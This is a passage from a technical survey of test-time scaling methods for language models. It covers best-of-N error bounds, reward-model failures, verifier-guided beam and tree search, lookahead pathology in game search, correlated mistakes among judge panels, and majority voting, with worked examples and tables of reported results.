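The first is the reward model's root-mean-square error ε, which is the square root of the average squared difference between score and true quality across the answers the generator ordinarily produces.

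The second is the coverage coefficient C, which Mukherjee and colleagues cap and which is unrelated to pass@N. Here, C is the average factor by which a better comparison system raises the probability of the answers it returns. If that system returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator produces them, C is 1/p.

Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of the better system by at most

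C/N + ε√N.

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the N samples is good enough, and the second accounts for the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N draws, so selection makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as in a single draw. The average squared error on the returned answer is therefore at most N times the single-draw average of ε², which makes the root-mean-square error at most ε√N.

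With C = 10, which corresponds to a solve rate of 10%, and ε = 0.01, the terms are as follows.

| Samples N | C/N | ε√N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is smallest near N = 160. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a bound of 1 at N = 10,000 is useless, because no system can fall short by more than 1. In general the minimum is at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error to a tenth multiplies this N by about 4.6.

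These figures show the shape of the bound but are too imprecise for choosing N, since restoring the logarithmic factor alone would move the minimum from 160 to about 440. For answers that are either right or wrong, Huang and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, in which e^(−N/C) replaces C/N. It is smallest near N = 50, at about 0.08, but its error term is unchanged, so it is just as useless at N = 10,000.

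### What the worst case leaves open

Huang and colleagues prove that the rising term in the upper bound cannot be removed without knowing more about the reward model than its average error. For any N and any ε up to 1/4, there is a generator and a reward model for which best-of-N falls short by about ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Two hypothetical reward models with the same ε illustrate how much depends on factors other than ε. Both score correct answers near 1 and wrong ones near 0, and the generator's solve rate is 10%.

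The first is off by 0.01 on every answer. It always scores right answers above wrong ones, so best-of-N accuracy equals coverage and approaches 100%.

The second is almost exact, except that it gives its highest score to one kind of wrong answer, which makes up one in 10,000 samples. An error of 1 on a ten-thousandth of the answers also gives ε = 0.01. With 100 samples, the bad answer turns up 1% of the time and accuracy is 99%. With 10,000 samples, it turns up 63% of the time and accuracy falls to 37%. With 100,000, it is almost certain to turn up, and accuracy is close to zero.

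The lower bound comes from cases like the second model, where the errors are on answers so rare that only a large sample includes them. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. The example can also change with N, so the theorem doesn't describe how any single reward model's accuracy falls as samples are added. Huang and colleagues note that average squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

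A second lower bound shows that best-of-N can fall short by about ε^(2/3) even with the best N, while the best possible method falls short by about ε, if C is small. For ε = 0.01, these shortfalls are roughly 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The method that closes this gap relies less on the highest scores.

### Four reward models on the same questions

Huang and colleagues then measured how often the decline happens. They drew about 20,000 responses to each question from several small open models and simulated best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. They used four open reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion).

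On GSM8K with OASST, accuracy rose and then fell, while the average score of the selected answers kept rising. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from one sample to 8,192.

| Generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |

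Selecting answers with OASST made all four generators less accurate than taking the first answer. Independent errors can't cause this, so OASST must give some of its highest scores to wrong answers in particular. Llama-RM and ArmoRM produced large gains from the same responses. The contrast was greater on the harder MATH problems, where Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 20% with OASST and more than doubled with Llama-RM.

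The larger reward models did better on GSM8K, but their training also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. Even where 8,192 samples improved accuracy, it may have peaked at a smaller number. Although OASST was harmful in some cases, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3-3B on college mathematics and chemistry questions by about 17%, with a wide margin of error.

For one GSM8K question, the researchers plotted the scores of correct and wrong answers separately. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring answer was correct, so the limit of best-of-N accuracy on such a question is 100%. In several other combinations of generator, task and reward model, best-of-N accuracy also rose throughout the range they tested.

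### Results with newer reward models

With small reward models, accuracy still rises and then falls. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With the OASST reward model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. It fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy also rose and then fell with two small models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, released in 2025, and both did worse than the older OASST.

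One of the errors was on a word problem about laundry. Sarah washes 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond washes half as much as Sarah. The answer is the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, 100 pounds. One response, written in four numbered steps, calculated Raymond's amount as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's and got 50. OASST ranked this response first out of 1,000. On another problem, OASST ranked a short, correct solution 976th out of 1,000.

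Unlike the short solution, the laundry response also did not give its final answer in the required format. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from the reward model's preference for long explanations in the wrong format, which a stricter prompt or a more lenient grader might reduce. Yu and colleagues found that selecting the most typical responses, without using the reward scores, gave 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard at 512 samples, and that using the scores lowered accuracy on those tasks.

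*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) also found an effect of difficulty, with best-of-N becoming less reliable on hard prompts as N increased. This was a small experiment on film reviews, with a 270-million-parameter model and a sentiment classifier as the ground truth.

Other recent results show no decline. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), accuracy kept rising with N under every scoring method tested when the generator was weak. With a stronger generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it levelled off at a small N. The likely reason for the difference is that a weak generator often produces no correct answer in a small sample, so additional draws make it more likely that the reward model has one to select. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that two of the 8-billion-parameter models it introduced improved more with additional samples than any other reward model in the comparison. The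 small models that declined on GSM8K belong to the same Skywork family, so good training data doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the decline.

Many evaluations sample too few candidates to detect a decline. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models by best-of-N on seven benchmarks, but with only 16 candidates per prompt. At that number, a fault that affects only the top 1% of scores would leave about 85% of selections unchanged.

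## Search guided by scores on partial solutions

Best-of-N and rejection sampling score only complete answers, so the generator finishes a solution even if it makes an error in the second line. Search methods score partial solutions, drop those with low scores, and use the saved computation on the others.

The simplest common method is beam search over reasoning steps, where a step is usually a line or a short paragraph. Suppose the search keeps 4 partial solutions and tries 8 continuations of each. The generator writes 32 possible first steps, a scorer rates them, and the search keeps the top 4 and discards the other 28. The generator then writes 8 possible second steps for each of the 4, and the search again keeps the top 4 of the 32 candidates. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

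The scorer is usually a learned model. A process reward model estimates whether the steps so far are correct, while an outcome value model estimates the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from this point. The two estimates can differ. For example, a step that only restates the problem is correct, so a process reward model may score it highly even though it doesn't bring the generator closer to the answer.

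Tree search methods keep old branches so that they can return to them. Best-first search extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search picks a promising branch, adds a step, and has the generator complete the solution from there. It then uses the score of the finished solution to update the average score of every step that led to it.

### Why rejecting a step costs more than rejecting an answer

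In repeated sampling, rejecting a correct answer usually just means drawing more samples. When beam search rejects a correct step, it also loses every solution that would have followed from that step. If it kept no other correct path, accurate scores at later steps can't recover one, so rejecting correct steps reduces coverage.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the generator gets each step right half the time, so that about one complete solution in 1,000 is correct. A search keeps one partial solution and writes four candidates for each step. At least one of the four is correct 94% of the time, so with a perfect scorer the search gets all ten steps right 52% of the time. It uses about as much compute as writing four complete solutions, which would include a correct one only 0.4% of the time.

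Now suppose the scorer keeps a correct step 95% of the time when there is one. A correct path survives ten prunings with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the search's success rate drops from 52% to 31%. Generating more candidates can make a correct step almost certain to be available, but it can't raise the success rate above about 60%. The coverage of repeated sampling passes 60% after about 930 samples and continues to rise. Even with this scorer, search is far better than repeated sampling on a small budget, but worse on a very large one.

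| Chance of keeping a correct step | Survives 10 prunings | Survives 30 prunings |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |

These figures assume a single correct path and independent errors. Keeping more partial solutions helps if several of them are correct. Running the search again also helps, and two independent runs would raise 60% to 84%. Neither helps much if the scorer consistently gives low scores to the method needed to solve the problem.

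He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove results on both sides of this trade-off. They study a search that ranks partial answers by the generator's own probabilities, estimated from samples, and uses a reward model only at the end. In the worst case, if the correct next token has a 1-in-50 chance, a search that draws 156 samples at each step still loses the correct answer at least half the time. The samples include the correct token about three times on average, but rare wrong tokens crowd it out.

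Filtering out rarely sampled tokens greatly reduces the number of samples the search needs, to one that grows only polynomially with the length of the answer. The guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially many samples. But the proof assumes that the correct partial answer is the most probable one at every length, in which case always taking the most probable token would already give the right answer. Without this assumption, a search that keeps one path will in some cases lose the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

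### Search compared with repeated sampling

The crossover in the example also appears in experiments. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of final solutions from beam search and repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and guided beam search with either an outcome value model or a process reward model. Beam search tried eight continuations of each path it kept.

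On GSM8K with a process reward model, a search that kept one path scored more than 20 percentage points higher than a single sample. With 16 paths, the search scored lower than repeated sampling with 16 samples, and with 32 of each it was about 5 points lower. On MATH with an outcome value model, repeated sampling overtook the search at 4 samples and led by about 20 points at 32.

The next table gives the search's lead in coverage on MATH, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath 7B. Level 5 is the hardest.

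| MATH level | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | Process model, 1 path | Process model, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search fell furthest behind on hard problems, where complete correct solutions are rare, even though those are the problems it is meant for. The process reward models may have done worse partly because their training data had noisy and missing labels.

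The comparison favors search because it matches only the number of finished solutions, not the compute used. The search generated eight candidates at every step for each path, so its single path took about as much compute as eight full samples.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each partial solution several times, and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the value model, viable partial solutions were available but the search discarded them all. In the other failures, the generator produced no viable candidate at some step. Increasing the number of candidates produced more viable ones, but the scorer hardly got better at keeping one. Lack of variety may also contribute, since the 32 final solutions of a search can all descend from the same few early steps, while 32 separate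 samples each start from scratch.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) had earlier found that beam search consistently beat best-of-N on questions of medium difficulty, with budgets of 4 to 256 generations. According to slides from a Georgia Tech lecture on the paper, beam search showed some overoptimization on easy questions, and no method did well on the hardest ones. At low budgets, choosing the search method by question difficulty roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

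The two studies agree that search with a small budget helps most on problems of medium difficulty. They differ on large budgets, where the earlier work found beam search and best-of-N about equal. This is probably because best-of-N also relies on a learned scorer to choose its answer, so scoring errors hurt both methods. Coverage, by contrast, assumes that repeated sampling has a perfect final check, which makes search look worse than it would to a user who has only the learned scorer.

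### Newer process reward models

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the accuracy of best-of-8 sampling and tree search on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a process reward model from the same family. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search up to 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. Best-first search averaged only 46.0%.

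The scores were less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search uses scores from throughout the solution, including these less informative ones, while best-of-N uses only those near the end. This may also explain why Monte Carlo tree search, which uses only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

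Process reward models also perform worse outside the subject they were trained on. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues tested this in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on MATH problems. They also trained a second version of the reward model to predict the chance of eventual success. The searches kept five paths and tried five continuations of each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

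| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| 25 samples, vote weighted by score | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search, chance of success | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Randomised step choice, both scores | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 |

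Beam search guided by step-correctness scores did better than a single sample in mathematics but worse in the other three subjects. In tests on smaller sets of questions, larger budgets also lowered its accuracy on science and olympiad problems, though it remained competitive on MATH.

The method in the last row accepts each proposed step with a probability that rises with its scores, so a step with a low score is unlikely to be accepted but isn't ruled out. It then takes a vote among five solutions. Randomness accounts for only part of its lead, since beam search with both scores and a vote averaged 60.8% over the five subjects, compared with 63.1% for the randomised method.

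Other recent results are more favourable to search. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), beam search with a process reward model made Qwen2.5-3B about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept the generator and beam width fixed and compared several ways of training the scorer. One scorer trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse than the others, and its results varied more as the search tried more continuations. The best scorer beat one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9% on two test sets when each path had 12 continuations.

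Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) also show how much the scorer matters in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They ran beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, keeping one to four paths and trying the same number of continuations of each. They scored paths with either a process reward model or perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the generator that wrote it. Lower perplexity counted as better.

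| Generator | Perplexity, 1 path | Perplexity, 4 paths | Process model, 1 path | Process model, 4 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

On one biology question, perplexity scoring gave a path to the wrong answer −3.0405 and the correct path −3.0496, so the wrong path ranked higher. The gap between the top two candidates was below 0.1 in 44% of the biology selections examined. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, also found that accuracy stayed flat or fell when eight open models used their own probabilities to guide wider beam searches.

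Dalal and colleagues also propose a limit on how many candidates to compare at each step. They assume that one candidate is correct, that its quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that scoring errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best-scoring wrong candidate overtakes that of the correct one at roughly

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)),

which is about 3 candidates if Δ = σ, 8 if Δ = 2σ and 91 if Δ = 3σ. They expect search to do harm beyond this point, but that doesn't follow from their assumptions, because the correct candidate is always the likeliest to win. With nine candidates and Δ = 2σ, it wins about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for a random pick. The drop below a single sample with perplexity therefore points, as it did for best-of-N, to a scorer that favours wrong steps in particular.

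### How small errors build up, and what backtracking can repair

Small errors can also add up without any single pruning going badly wrong. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, published at ICLR 2026, analyse this for a method that picks steps at random and never prunes outright. For a pass/fail task, define the value of a partial solution as the probability that the generator would complete it correctly. If a system picks each next step with probability proportional to

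(generator's probability of the step) × (value after the step),

it produces only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the generator's own correct ones. With exact values, this can be exponentially faster than waiting for complete correct solutions to turn up.

In practice the values are estimates. In one of their examples, the generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The scorer's only error is that it overrates a partial string by 10% when the last letter is an a. The system then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 letters has about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, and chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than 100. Every string is still correct, so the error affects only which correct answers the system gives.

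Quality does fall in the second example. The system writes a string of zeros and ones, and the reward is higher when there are more ones. With exact scores, it would pick a one 73% of the time. But the scorer is one step late, so its score reflects every digit except the newest. Both options for the next digit therefore get the same score, and the system picks ones only half the time. The late score does show whether the previous digit was a good choice, but a system that only moves forward can't change it.

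The remedy is a random walk that can delete steps as well as add them. At each move, the weight for going back one step is the current partial solution's score. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability of that step times the score after it. Suppose the current score is 0.3, and there are two possible next steps, each with probability 0.5 and a score of 0.1. The weight for going back is 0.3 and the total weight for going forward is 0.1, so the walk goes back 75% of the time. The low scores ahead suggest that 0.3 was too high. If the current score had been 0.1, in line with the scores ahead, the walk would be equally likely to go either way. (It also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

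When a step is scored too high, the walk moves to it too often, but the same inflated score also makes the walk more likely to backtrack from it, and the two effects cancel. In the long run, how often the walk visits a finished answer depends only on the generator's probability of producing that answer and on that answer's final score. Errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes to reach these proportions, but don't change them.

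Rohatgi and colleagues prove this assuming that the scores of finished answers are exact and every partial score is within a factor 1 + ε of the true value. For an answer of H steps, the walk takes on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run may stop partway through an answer, so getting a complete one may take on the order of H runs. The total is about H³ moves, which a modified walk reduces to H².

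The requirement on partial scores rules out a scorer that gives zero to a step that could still lead to a correct answer. Requiring exact final scores amounts to assuming a perfect verifier for finished answers. A weaker result can be proved without these two conditions, as long as the errors are moderate on average over the answers the system should produce. The walk then gives most of those answers a reasonable share of their intended probability, so best-of-N can pick among them, but the bound on the number of moves grows like H⁵.

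The experiments used small tasks, such as completing strings of brackets, writing test cases for a Python function and writing sentences without the letter "e". Backtracking generally brought the mix of answers closer to the intended mix, or made the text more coherent, but it usually required more computation. The experiments did not include mathematical reasoning.

### Deeper search in games

Researchers on game playing ran into a similar problem around 1980. Chess programs typically use minimax search, which looks a few moves ahead, uses an evaluation function to estimate how good each resulting position is, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Dana Nau and Donald Beal found that in some games deeper search gives worse moves, contrary to what programmers expected. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a 1985 conference paper,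 describes Nau's result that for a large class of games and evaluation functions, decisions become increasingly random as the search gets deeper, unless it reaches the end of the game.

In a simple model, searching deeper can make a program's judgments worse. Suppose every position has two legal moves, the side to move wins 62% of positions at every depth, and wins and losses otherwise occur at random. The program's evaluation misjudges 10% of positions, also at random. A program that looks two moves ahead then misjudges 14% of positions. Looking four moves ahead raises this to 19%, and looking ten ahead raises it to 39%, about the same as always guessing that the side to move wins. The error grows because a position is lost only if every move from it loses, so a single wrong evaluation can reverse the result, and deeper searches rely on many more evaluations.

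This problem mostly doesn't occur in real games. *Research Re: search & Re-search* cites several studies in which deeper search was associated with better play, and notes that minimax depends on a strong correlation between the value of a position and the values of those that follow it. In chess, a side that is well ahead usually stays ahead after the next move, whereas the model above has no such continuity.

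A 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, described in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), found the problem most pronounced in games with many possible moves, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation that takes only a few distinct values. Some parts of chess show it, as do some versions of Kalah, a board game played with seeds. Changing the evaluation function can remove the problem, as the 1985 paper showed for one artificial game.

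Beam search over reasoning steps has no opponent, so the minimax results don't apply to it directly. But reasoning shares two of the conditions that Nau and colleagues identified. There are an enormous number of possible next steps, and partial solutions that look almost the same can have very different chances of success, because a single wrong step can ruin a solution that was going well.

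## Votes and panels of judges that share mistakes

Since wrong acceptances limit accuracy, an obvious remedy is to have several judges check each answer and go by the majority. How well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### What extra judges can do

Suppose a model judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If nine such judges err independently, at least five of them accept a wrong answer, giving it a majority, 2% of the time. With 25 judges, a wrong answer gets a majority 0.04% of the time. Lu's proof covers this case, showing that a majority vote over independent checks reduces the error.

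Now suppose the judges share some mistakes. One in eight wrong answers is so plausible that each judge accepts it 90% of the time, and each judge accepts the others 10% of the time. A single judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers, so testing one judge would not reveal that the judges share mistakes. The table shows the majority's false positive rate f and the resulting limit on accuracy at a solve rate of 10%. In both cases the judges err independently on correct answers, and a majority of nine accepts 98% of them.

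| Judges | f, independent mistakes | Limit | f, shared mistakes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31% | 20% | 31% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% | 15% | 41% |
| 9 | 2% | 85% | 13% | 46% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 99.7% | 12.5% | 47% |

When the judges share mistakes, f levels off at one in eight as the panel grows. A large panel accepts nearly every answer that a single judge is more likely than not to accept, and rejects nearly every other answer. Adding judges therefore removes the random error but not the shared error.

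### When extra calls lower the limit

In the example, more judges still help a little. Iyengar works out exactly when they do harm. In this model each answer has its own probability of passing a single call to a judge, and repeated calls on that answer are independent. Write T_k for the share of correct answers that a majority of k calls accepts, and F_k for the share of wrong ones. Going from one call to k calls lowers the limit on accuracy exactly when

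F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

Voting does harm when it raises the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate because, as shown earlier, the limit at a given solve rate depends only on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate.

In Iyengar's example, the solve rate is 40%. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass each call with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.05. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, extra calls leave the true positive rate unchanged and lower the limit from 56% to 50%.

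However, a panel that accepts more wrong answers than a single judge can still raise the limit. If every correct answer instead passes each call with probability 0.6, a very large panel accepts all of them, and the limit rises from 46% to 53%.

The condition applies to the limit at large N. With few samples, extra calls also affect how often the system finds no acceptable answer.

### How much the mistakes of real judges overlap

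In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven developers overlap. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

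If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones, in the sense that their average vote is equally noisy. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r. Kohli found r = 0.39 on the main set of 1,000 pairs, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 and any number of similar judges worth at most 2.6. The made-up panel above is in the same range. Its judges' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.44, so nine of them count as two.

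All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached 94%. On two other sets of language questions and one set of paired answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a user would need labelled data to know which judge was best.

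Some of the overlap in the judges' mistakes may come from ambiguous questions, where the judges share a defensible reading that most people did not choose. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Rewording the prompt barely changed the overlap in the judges' errors, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using judges from different developers helped little in Kohli's data, where errors correlated at about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

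Judges on other panels share errors to a similar degree, but studies differ on how much it helps to vary the models and prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it beat every individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were worth 3.5 independent votes, and neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors. Even at the cross-family correlation of 0.34, a panel of any size is worth at most about three independent votes, so choosing judges from different families helps but leaves them far from independent.

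### Eight judges on mathematics and science answers

These studies measure how well panels label or compare texts. To study how shared mistakes affect repeated sampling, Iyengar used data released by Weaver's developers, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.1 70B and verdicts from eight model judges. Each call went to one of the eight judges at random, so any nine calls used at least one judge more than once.

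On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at the same average rate, the share would have been about 15%.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong acceptances, 1 to 9 calls | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in right acceptances, 1 to 9 calls | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which the limit falls | 61% | 14% or fewer |
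| Average limit, 1 call | 72% | 57% |
| Average limit, 9 calls | 72% | 64% |
| Measured gain in accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

MATH-500 barely meets the condition for harm. A single call accepts 51% of wrong answers, and nine calls accept 53%. Voting lowers the limit on most questions, but by so little that the average hardly changes. On GPQA, nine calls added 1.2 points of accuracy with 4 samples per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. In Iyengar's fitted model, verdicts on wrong answers are much closer to independent on GPQA than on MATH-500, and independence makes voting effective.

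Average acceptance rates predict a gain of 10.0 points on GPQA with 64 samples, about twice the real gain, because they don't account for how the judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar kept each question's own rates together, the forecast was 4.6 points.

### Giving better verifiers more weight

A plain majority vote gives accurate and inaccurate judges equal weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* introduces Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and model judges and weights each by its estimated accuracy. Weaver first turns every score into a pass or a fail. As with a single verifier, each pass then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by t/f, and each fail multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). A pass from a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 9. About twelve passes from verifiers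 with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5 have the same effect.

Computing t and f directly would require many labelled answers. Weaver uses labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate the overall share π of correct answers and to set the pass thresholds. It infers the rest from how often verifiers agree. If verifiers i and j err independently, then

P(both accept) = π·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − π)·fᵢ·fⱼ.

Each verifier's overall acceptance rate equals πtᵢ + (1 − π)fᵢ, which gives another equation. Weaver searches for the values of t and f that best fit all these equations at once.

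As an example, take two equally accurate verifiers that each accept half of all answers, when half of the answers are correct. If both accept the same answer 41% of the time, the equations give t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. (They also allow t = 0.1 and f = 0.9, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance.)

Shared mistakes break this inference. Suppose two verifiers both accept the longer half of the answers, and length is unrelated to correctness. They accept together 50% of the time, so the equations give t = 1 and f = 0, the values for a perfect verifier, even though both are no better than chance. Adding a third verifier with independent errors would reveal the problem, because it would agree with them only as often as chance predicts. But if most of the panel favors long answers, their agreement looks like accuracy.

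Despite this weakness, Weaver worked very well in its developers' tests. The table shows accuracy when Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers per question. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote over answers | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
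| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Kohli, by contrast, found that weighting gained almost nothing. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. This is probably because Kohli's judges were about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36% on the main set, so weighting them differently could help little. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weaver's reward models also learn from different data and objectives than model judges do, which may make their mistakes less alike. Adding verifiers still had diminishing returns, which Weaver's developers attribute to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

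In Iyengar's test, described earlier, the Weaver score did better than the model judges on MATH-500 but worse on GPQA, where it reached only about 43%. Iyengar doesn't explain why. The test used a larger set of 646 GPQA questions and an older generator, so it doesn't directly contradict the 72.1% that Weaver's developers reported.

The developers' own experiments suggest one explanation: Weaver depends heavily on its settings when the questions are hard. Some verifiers did no better than chance on GPQA, so it matters which ones Weaver leaves out. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 52.0% with all the verifiers and 72.7% without those that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. The same change raised accuracy on MATH-500 only from 90.4% to 90.8%. Replacing the tuned pass thresholds with a fixed one lowered accuracy by about 21 points on GPQA Diamond and 4 on MATH-500. Settings that worked well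 on one set of questions may have worked badly on the larger set.

### Letting the answers vote

Majority voting over answers needs no judge, but it works like a verifier that scores each answer by how many samples agree with it. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the generator repeats the same mistakes across samples.

Suppose a generator answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first, no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, so with enough samples the correct answer wins the vote almost every time. On the second, all the wrong samples give the same answer, which appears 60% of the time. The vote on this question is right 40% of the time with one sample, 27% with nine and about 2% with 101.

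Bay and Yearick prove that, as samples increase, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. On a question where the most common answer is wrong, voting accuracy falls to zero, while coverage rises to 100% if the model sometimes gives the correct answer.

Average accuracy can therefore rise and then fall. Suppose every question in a benchmark has two possible answers, and the generator is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the others.

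| Samples | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 69.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 38% | 68.9% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The vote on easy questions stops changing after a few samples. Accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly as more samples are added, because the wrong answer is only slightly more common than the right one.

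In Bay and Yearick's measurements, accuracy levelled off and did not visibly fall. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the questions. So more than half of the vote's successes came from questions the model got wrong at least half the time, where the correct answer won because its wrong answers were split among different alternatives.

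### Nemotron at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

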